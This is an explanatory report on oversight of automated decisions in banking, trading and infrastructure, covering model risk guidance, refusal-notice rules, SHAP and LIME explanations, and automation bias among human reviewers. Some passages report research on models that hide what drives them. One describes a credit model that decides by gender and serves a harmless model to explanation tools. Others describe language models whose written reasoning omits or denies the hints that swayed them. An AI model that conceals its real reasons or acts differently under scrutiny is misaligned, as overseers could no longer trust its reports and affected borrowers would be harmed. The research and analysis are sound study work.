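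When a bank buys a model, the vendor may keep the model's code, data or method secret. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies still expect the bank to learn in outline how the model works and to check its results against outcomes. The bank can check the results without the vendor's secrets, but it can learn how the model works only as far as the vendor or the contract allows.

### Generative and agentic AI in US banks

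The agencies left out generative and agentic AI, so banks choose their own controls for it. The bulletin that announced the change, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a formal request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC did publish a request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

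Examiners have been asking banks about AI anyway. In June, supervisors wanted to know whether banks had kill switches and plans for failures, according to unnamed sources cited in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were also asking how banks could shut down autonomous systems and trace what AI agents had decided, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have their own examination questions and risk tiers.

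On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what agencies used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary chatbots as well as anything more powerful. The framework's central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative scale that puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

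The framework is more specific about human oversight than either version of the model guidance. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, and that too many approvals or too little time can make the review ineffective. The suggested controls for agents include kill switches, caps on how fast an agent can act, and fallback processes that the bank has tested. They also account for a system that is technically working but doing the wrong thing, which a plan written only for outages would miss.

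The OCC also says banks may set up procedures to undo harmful actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. After an error that affects customers, a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the repair is complete. The parents refused under version 8 would need something similar.

But the framework does not require banks to do any of this. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The framework is also aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. A conventional credit model like version 8, which may make thousands of decisions a month, falls mainly under the April guidance, which does not mention customer remediation.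 There seems little reason for a wrongly refused borrower's remedy to depend on which kind of software made the mistake.

### The United Kingdom keeps its expectations

Britain moved in the other direction. Its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), had set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their required capital. From 16 April 2026, the day before the US agencies replaced SR 11-7, the PRA expects those firms to judge their stress-test models by the same standard, according to its *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026).

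The five principles of SS1/23 cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The process resembles that of SR 11-7 but differs in two ways that matter for oversight. First, a firm should make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so that someone senior is accountable for failures. Second, it should consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that have a material effect on decisions, even if they do not count as models. The 2026 US guidance excludes such software.

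SS1/23 is not a rule, and the PRA (2026) says a firm does not have to meet its expectations to have its capital models approved. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nonetheless describes it as having "enforcement bite", a description that would be hard to apply to SR 26-2.

The PRA has not added separate rules for AI. At two meetings in October 2025 on how to apply SS1/23, it discussed machine-learning systems with 21 firms (PRA, 2025). Most participants at separate AI roundtables saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, according to a letter to ministers that RegAlert reproduced. Most of them came from the industry that such rules would bind, so their view is weak evidence that the current expectations are enough.

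### Trading limits that need no judgement

All the bank rules above depend on somebody noticing a problem and deciding what to do. That is too slow for automated trading, so regulators require controls that act automatically.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give it to their customers. These brokers must have controls that reject any order that would take the broker or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look mistaken because of their price, their size or signs of duplication.

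Suppose a customer's program means to sell 1,000 shares at $40 each but sends an order for 1,000,000. The order is worth $40 million, which exceeds the broker's cap of $5 million per order, so the broker's system rejects it before it reaches the exchange. This check doesn't require anyone to know why the program sent the order, so it works equally well on hand-written programs and opaque learned ones.

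Order caps and credit thresholds can miss repeated orders. If the same program sends 10,000 orders for $4,000 each, the total is again $40 million, but each order passes the cap and the total may be within the customer's credit threshold. To catch this, the broker needs a check on repetition or on size over a short period. The EU's rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, explicitly require a check on repetition. After a pre-set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

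A duty to supervise is much harder to check than a limit. If a firm must supervise its trading "reasonably", a regulator has to reconstruct what staff knew, how busy they were and whether they should have acted sooner. To check a limit, an auditor can send an oversized order in a test environment and see whether the system blocks it. Choosing the limit still takes judgement, since a $5 million cap may suit a pension fund but be useless for a customer who never trades more than $50,000. The SEC rule therefore adds supervisory duties to its limits. The broker must generally keep the controls under its own direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

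In lending, a human override is a safeguard against the machine, but on a trading desk it can be used, perhaps by a trader in a hurry, to release an order that a safety limit has blocked. The EU regulation allows such overrides only temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk management staff have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it.

Credit scoring has no good equivalent of the order cap. An order a thousand times larger than usual is obviously suspicious, but a wrong refusal looks just like a right one. A bank could halt automated lending if the refusal rate doubled within a day. That would catch a broken data feed but miss version 8's treatment of parents, who make up 1% of borrowers.

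Article 12 of the EU regulation also requires a kill function, with which a firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues where it trades. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one algorithm without stopping the others. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event, and compliance staff must always be in direct contact with whoever can use the kill function. Rule 15c3-5 has no explicit counterpart to Article 12, although a broker can block a customer's new orders by cutting that customer's threshold to zero.

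Cancelling orders does not undo trades. If the program has already bought $30 million of shares by the time someone uses the kill function, the firm owns them, and a person has to decide whether to keep them or sell them, possibly in a falling market. EU law requires trading venues to be able to cancel transactions in exceptional cases, but the firm that made the mistake can't do this itself.

### Advice and law for infrastructure

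Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Australia's cyber security centre published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with other US agencies and partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

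The agencies advise operators to check whether a task needs AI, and to ask vendors where their products contain it. They say people should remain responsible for safety, and an AI component should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. They are particularly doubtful about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and advise against letting them make safety decisions. They also warn that staff may lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. This advice is sensible, but it is not legally binding.

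The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the binding rules for the North American grid. Its standards become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them, and violations can bring large fines. NERC does not appear to have a standard specifically for AI. Its general standards require grid operators to staff control rooms with certified people who have the authority to act, and to make sure the state of the transmission system is assessed at least every 30 minutes, whether by a person or a tool. Operators must still meet the assessment requirement if a machine-learning tool that supports it fails.

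NERC's cybersecurity standards come closer to requiring rollback. For the more important control systems, operators must document the approved configuration, control changes to it, and maintain and regularly test recovery plans. But the standards cover only equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A system that forecasts tomorrow's demand would normally not be covered, and it also falls outside the high-risk category in the European Commission's draft guidelines. In both cases, regulators concentrate on systems that act directly on equipment and pay less attention to those that shape what operators expect.

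Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly restricts the state government's power to limit people's use of computing, but one section covers critical infrastructure facilities controlled wholly or partly by an AI system. It requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply, and the deployer may write the policy after the system is already running. The Act does not require a shutdown mechanism. An early version of the bill would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, so summaries of that version can mislead readers about the current law.

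### Explanation, override, stopping and reversal compared

Of the regimes in the table below, only the EU trading regulation currently has a binding requirement for a stop function for software. NERC requires plans for restoring certain systems, but none of the binding rules here requires a firm to correct decisions that a faulty system has already made.

| Regime | Legal force | Explanation | Override | Stopping | Reversal | Who must or should act |
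|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model guidance (2026) | Advice | Model's design and limitations | Not specified | Limits on use | Adjusting or rebuilding the model | Bank's managers and validators |
| OCC framework (2026) | Aid for examiners | Outputs traceable where the law demands reasons | Reviewer able to reject or change an action | Suspension, kill switches | Undoing actions, compensating customers | Reviewers and accountable executives |
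| PRA's SS1/23 | Supervisory expectation | Model's design and limitations | Adjustments to outputs | Restrictions on use | No duty to reopen decisions | Named senior manager |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding | None | Not specified | Automatic rejection of orders over a limit | None | Broker; chief executive certifies |
| EU Regulation 2017/589 | Binding | None for individual orders | Sign-off to release a blocked order | Automatic limits and a kill function | None for completed trades | Investment firm's trading, risk and compliance staff |
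| AI guidance from CISA and partners | Advice | Openness from vendors | People keep responsibility for safety | Safe failure of the AI component | Return to manual operation | Infrastructure operator |
| NERC standards | Binding | None | Certified staff with authority to act | No stop function specific to AI | Tested recovery plans for covered systems | Grid operator |
| Montana's 2025 law | Binding | None | None | None | None | Deployer, who must write a risk policy |

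## Can a decision by an opaque system be explained well enough to challenge it?

A returning parent whom version 8 of the bank's credit model turned down can challenge the refusal only if she finds out that the bank's data show her as unemployed for most of last year. A letter saying only that her score was too low gives her nothing to dispute, but if the letter mentions her employment history, she can reply with a note from her employer. She doesn't have to understand how 500 decision trees produced the score, but someone at the bank has to work out that her employment history counted against her. With an opaque model, the answer is an estimate that depends on the method used.

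### What a US lender must tell a refused borrower

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles people in the United States to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant in an adverse action notice. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's rule that a lender can't just say the applicant fell short of its internal standards or of a qualifying score.

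*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. These must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The commentary sets no number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment. If a model neither approves nor rejects an applicant and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's assessment.

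The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A letter to the returning parent could therefore give only "employment history" as the reason. She might conclude that she hasn't been in her job long enough, and never learn that the bank has recorded her as unemployed. Regulation B also doesn't require the bank to reconsider her case.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists another on the sample refusal forms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the guidance did not let lenders excuse themselves by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". Lenders still have the duty that the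 guidance explained, because it comes from the Act and the regulation. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that the CFPB restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". The outlet may have confused this with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which closely fits its description.

A more important change took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three amendments. None concerns refusal notices, but one removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use this kind of statistical analysis under ECOA. Version 8's fault, which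 probably hurts more women than men, is much easier to see across 1,000 applications than in one letter. Detecting such faults now depends more on individual notices, which are poorly suited to revealing a pattern.

### What the GDPR adds

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her credit standing too low. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

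An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman who was scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave to each of her characteristics, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the surrounding year, so that the woman could check this information.

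In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision, so that they can contest it. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

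The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For the returning parent, that could be "we would have approved the loan if our records had shown you in continuous employment for the past year". That explanation would expose the mistake at once and be far more useful to her than the two words that could satisfy US law.

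A clear explanation can still be false, as the Austrian customer had reason to suspect. British sub-postmasters faced a similar difficulty when they disputed the shortfalls reported by the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. The judgment in the Austrian customer's case partly addresses this problem by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Member states also can't make trade secrets a general ground for refusing such requests. A judge can therefore compare the explanation with the formula, but only if someone brings a case, and few people will do that over a phone contract.

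The right covers automated decisions within Article 22. Since *SCHUFA*, these can include a score that a lender draws on strongly. The right doesn't clearly cover a decision by a loan officer who considered the score along with several other factors.

### Article 86 and its exception for infrastructure

Article 86 of the AI Act fills some of that gap. It lets people ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that the deployer based on the output of a high-risk system from the Annex III list, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right exists only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the Dutch research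 programme AlgoSoc reads it as a supplement to the GDPR right.

The European Commission's *Article 86* excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. Suppose a high-risk system at a water utility wrongly detects a dangerous loss of pressure, and the operator shuts off a street on its advice. A resident who runs a home dialysis machine can't use Article 86 to find out why. The GDPR would help only if the system had used personal data to make a decision about the resident, and pressure readings are not personal data. The exception has some logic, since such decisions usually concern a district rather than the merits of one person's case, but the resident has at least as strong an interest in an answer as someone refused a phone contract.

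It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones until December 2027 the rules that decide which Annex III systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86. A lender could argue that no system is high-risk until then, so the right has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that the legislators did not postpone Article 86.

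### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

All these laws assume that the lender can find out which factors mattered. For an opaque model, the lender usually relies on a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a second method produces after the model has decided. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, reviews these methods for financial supervisors. It cites a survey of British financial firms in which SHAP was among the most widely used methods.

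SHAP uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the amount they would add to the winnings by joining, averaged over every possible order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP, the members are the applicant's features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for this applicant and the average prediction.

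Suppose a lender considers only two features and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. An applicant uses nearly all of her credit card limit (high utilisation) and has missed a payment. Her predicted risk is 10% with neither feature known, 16% with only the utilisation known, 14% with only the missed payment known, and 30% with both known. The lender has to divide the increase of 20 percentage points, from 10% to 30%, between the two features.

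| Order in which the features become known | Utilisation adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation first | 6 points (10 to 16) | 14 points (16 to 30) |
| Missed payment first | 16 points (14 to 30) | 4 points (10 to 14) |
| Average | 11 points | 9 points |

Utilisation is the main reason for the refusal, by 11 points to 9. For a model with n features, the general formula for feature i is

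φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the prediction when the lender knows only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million sets, so software either samples them or uses shortcuts that the model's structure allows.

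A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so it can't directly make a prediction from "only the features in S". When only the utilisation is known, SHAP keeps the applicant's utilisation, fills in the payment record with other people's records, and averages the resulting predictions. Someone has to choose those other people, who form the reference population.

Suppose the lender picks a different reference population, in which fewer people have missed payments and more are close to their card limits. The four predictions might then be 10%, 12%, 20% and 30%. Utilisation adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, an average of 6. The missed payment adds 10 or 18, an average of 14. The missed payment is now clearly the main reason, although the model, the applicant and the 30% risk are the same.

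US rules permit this kind of variation. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, a comparison with all applicants, or any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. The letter would name both features anyway if there were only two, but with 50 features and room for four reasons, the choice of population can determine whether the applicant learns about the one that is wrong.

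Shapley values are also easy to mistake for advice. An 11-point share doesn't mean that paying off the card would lower the applicant's risk by 11 points. For advice, she needs a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change to her data that would have altered the outcome, much as the EU judges suggested. Counterfactuals involve choices too, because there may be many such changes and the lender picks which to mention. If the lender then retrains the model, an applicant who has done what the letter described may still be refused.

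### When explanations disagree or mislead

Another common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The formula approximates how the model treats applicants similar to this one. SHAP instead takes the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for a population, and divides that difference among the features. The two methods can therefore rank the same features differently even when both work correctly.

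In a 2022 paper on what they called the disagreement problem, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including one of German loan applicants. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their own work and tended to resolve them with rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list a more basic problem, the lack of an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also warn that tiny changes in the data can produce drastically different explanations.

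A bank that is debugging its own model can handle this ambiguity by trying several methods. The problem is more serious in a dispute, because the bank chooses the method and has an interest in the result. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations can't serve their purpose when the two sides have opposing interests, because the ambiguity lets the stronger side choose a convenient account. A bank could do this without lying, by running two reputable methods and sending out whichever answer looked less embarrassing.

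Developers can also deliberately hide how a model makes decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that judged German loan applicants entirely by gender, then hid this from the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. Both methods query a model with artificial applicants, whose combinations of features are often unlike real people's. The researchers added a detector that sent artificial-looking applicants to a harmless second model. The explanations then mostly pointed to a harmless feature, although the trick worked better on LIME than on SHAP.

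This model was a demonstration, and a lender who copied it would be taking a large legal risk. Simply comparing refusal rates for men and women would expose a model that decides by gender, with no need for an explanation method. Supervisors therefore have good reason to treat explanations of single decisions as a supplement to outcome statistics, which makes the CFPB's retreat from those statistics harder to defend.

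### Do explanations help the loan officer?

Explanations also go to the officer who approves or rejects the model's recommendation. Experiments have given mixed results on whether seeing the reasons helps the officer catch more of the model's mistakes.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, seemingly in part because a plausible reason is persuasive in itself. An overseer needs explanations that help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

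Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested a model closer to a credit score. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model whose weights only some of them could see. Those who saw a simple model's weights were better at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow its good predictions more closely. They were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an odd apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted these participants.

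In a 2023 paper, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations do reduce over-reliance. Their participants solved mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations helped when the maze was hard and checking the explanation took much less effort than finding the route. On easy mazes they made little difference. They concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and that many earlier experiments had used explanations that were no easier to check than the task was to do.

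None of these participants were loan officers with their jobs at stake, and anyone can see the right answer to a maze. Still, the last result fits lending quite well. An officer can check "Unemployed for nine months last year" against a payslip in seconds, which may save the returning parent from a refusal. "Employment history: +6 points" may accurately describe the model's reasoning, but it gives the officer nothing to check.

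### When a language model states its own reasons

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in a text called a chain of thought. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. A bank may still be tempted to use it almost unchanged in a refusal letter, because it reads like an officer's notes.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not the method it had used.

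Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the problem on a larger scale in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Further training on hard problems raised the rate at first, but it soon levelled off, still far too low for the reasoning to be reliable. In 2026 William Walden extended the experiment and found that reasoning models would deny using a hint even when asked directly about unusual content in the question.

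Other work is more encouraging about hard problems. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when a task was too difficult to complete without written working, models struggled to hide what they were doing, because the working had to appear in the text. That helps someone who monitors an AI agent through a long task. It helps less with credit decisions, since a capable model can decide whether to refuse a loan without writing anything down. The influence of a postcode or a foreign-sounding name might therefore never appear in its written working.

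A lender that copies a language model's stated reasons into a refusal letter cannot be sure that they are the factors "actually considered", as Regulation B requires. It can get better evidence by experiment, such as removing an employment gap from the file and checking whether the answer changes. It would have to run each version of the file many times, because a language model may give different answers to identical inputs.

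### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read instead. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so any explanation used alongside the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in.

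Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and age. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. Its questionnaire covers more than 130 factors. Rudin and colleagues produced a rule list that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, fits in a few lines, and is about as accurate. Neither is very accurate, so the example mainly shows that a secret and complicated model may predict no better than a simple, readable one.

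In tests on other tabular data, a readable model also performed about as well as an opaque one. Researchers at Microsoft compared their "explainable boosting machine", which learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, with XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees. They measured how often each model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a dataset for predicting people's income, the readable model scored 0.928, XGBoost 0.927 and logistic regression 0.907. On credit card fraud, the first two tied at 0.981 and logistic regression scored 0.979. The developers chose these tests for their own product.

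The choice of readable model matters, though. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit-scoring datasets in 2015, and several were significantly more accurate than logistic regression, then the industry standard. A bank that moves from trees back to logistic regression may well lose accuracy that it could keep with a better additive model. The argument is weaker for data that doesn't come in tables. Nobody has a readable model that matches neural networks at interpreting images or free text, and Rudin's claim that the trade-off isn't inevitable allows for such cases.

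Banks can also point to people who benefit from small gains in accuracy. If a complex model lets a lender approve 2,000 more applicants a year at the same default rate, those applicants would be refused loans if the bank gave the model up, and they wouldn't know to complain. Rudin would make the bank show that the gain exists. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well, or, as a milder alternative, that organisations should report how well readable models do. This seems right for credit scoring. Comparing the models costs a bank very little, and if the complex one is no more accurate, the bank has no good reason to make applicants rely on estimates.

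A readable model wouldn't have solved every problem in this example. If the bank had replaced version 8 with an additive model, its staff could have seen a curve showing that risk rises with months of unemployment. The curve would have looked sensible, and staff couldn't have learned from it that the data recorded parental leave as unemployment. The apartment experiment also suggests that people don't reliably catch errors just because they can see a model's weights.

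Even the choice of main reason remains partly arbitrary. Suppose a simple scorecard gives an applicant 20 points for card use and 30 for payment history. Applicants who barely passed averaged 40 on each, so she fell further short of them on card use. All applicants averaged 45 on card use and 60 on payment history, so she fell further short of that group on payment history. The bank's letter could lawfully put either reason first. Unlike with SHAP, she or her lawyer could read the whole scorecard and see exactly how each fact affected her score.

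### What supervisors might accept instead

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are less strict than Rudin. They agree that banks could have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, and suggest that supervisors may need to require several explanation methods for a black box, since one may not be enough. They also point out that bank rules require more scrutiny of riskier models, and a lack of explainability makes a model riskier, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it. Models from outside suppliers make this problem worse. In a 2024 survey by British regulators, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a supplier's model unfit for use if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

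Their boldest proposal is a waiver that would let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. The supervisor would require safeguards such as frequent stability tests, monitoring of outputs, automatic circuit breakers and more human oversight, and the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest limiting the types of loan covered or setting a minimum for the calculated risk.

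This is a reasonable bargain for risks that fall on the bank. If an opaque model underestimates losses, a capital floor limits the damage even if no one can explain the error. It works less well for a refused borrower, who gains nothing from the model's better average performance and still needs a reason she can dispute. Extra human oversight is also a doubtful substitute for an explanation, because the overseer may lack the same information as the applicant. A waiver for consumer lending would make more sense if the bank also had to offer a new decision by someone who reviews the documents without seeing the score.

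## Do human overseers catch the system's errors?

Suppose a bank's credit model makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 2% of them, or 200, wrong. A loan officer reviews them all and overturns 60% of the wrong ones but also, by mistake, 3% of the 9,800 right ones. The officer corrects 120 errors and introduces 294 new ones, so the bank ends up with 374 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would have had without the officer.

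In general, if the system errs at rate e, and the overseer overrides a share h of wrong outputs and a share f of right ones, the final error rate is

e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

The overseer misses an error in e(1 − h) of cases and overrides a correct output in (1 − e)f of cases. In the example, these are 0.8% and 2.94%, or 3.74% in total. The formula assumes that each override reverses the result, as it does when the only choices are to approve or refuse.

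Oversight reduces errors only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the officer must be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one, but this officer is only 20 times as likely. If the model were wrong 20% of the time, a ratio above 4 would be enough, and the same officer would cut the error rate to 10.4%. A reviewer who reduces errors can therefore start adding them when the bank adopts a more accurate model, even if the reviewer's behaviour doesn't change.

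The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. The officer prevents 120 errors and causes 294, so the review is still worth having if a prevented error would have done more than 2.45 times as much harm as a new one. The difference in harm can be far greater in a control room. If an engineer wrongly doubts a demand forecast and starts a spare generator, the grid operator wastes some fuel, but trusting a forecast that is much too low could leave homes without power. An engineer whose doubts are usually wrong can therefore still be worth employing. In lending, the value of the review depends on whose losses count. A bank that considers only its own money will value an officer who stops bad loans, and may hardly notice that the same officer turns away good applicants.

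The formula also uses averages. An officer who catches 60% of errors overall may catch none of version 8's errors about returning parents if nothing in those parents' files looks odd. An officer's h also depends on how often the system fails.

### Why overseers miss errors

An officer who reviews 30 recommendations a day from the model with the 2% error rate will see a wrong one less than once a day on average, and nothing will distinguish it from the others. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers missed 7% of the tools in cluttered pictures when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

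In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means checking an automated process too little, and concluded that attention is central to both. When an automated task has been running well, someone with several jobs to do checks it less because the other jobs seem to need more attention. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the checks seem unnecessary and the person checks even less, until a noticeable failure reverses the trend. This happens to both experts and beginners, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

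Overseers can miss a system's errors even after looking at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which an overseer never consults easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the overseer knows about the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. A loan officer shows the weak form by not opening the payslip, and the strong form by reading it, seeing twice the income that the model used, and deciding that the model must be right. More time per file might lead an officer to open the payslip, but it would do little for one who has read it and still trusts the model more.

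Sometimes no overseer would have enough time to check the system's output. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked computer scientists and psychologists to review an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which leaves less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Jovchevski and colleagues would not classify errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. That seems right, and it puts the responsibility on whoever set the workload.

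The system's output can also anchor the overseer's judgement. A loan officer who sees a default risk of 12% before opening the file will tend to adjust from that figure and may adjust too little. The officer might have estimated 4% from the documents alone, but after seeing the score may come down only to 9%, which is still above the bank's 8% cut-off.

Agreeing with the model is often safer for the officer's career too. If the officer overrides a refusal and the borrower defaults, the file shows who approved the loan, whereas nobody finds out about a wrongly confirmed refusal because there is no loan to default on. People may also leave errors uncorrected for much smaller reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort,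 and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

### From flight simulators to mammograms

Much of the early research used flight simulators. In a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

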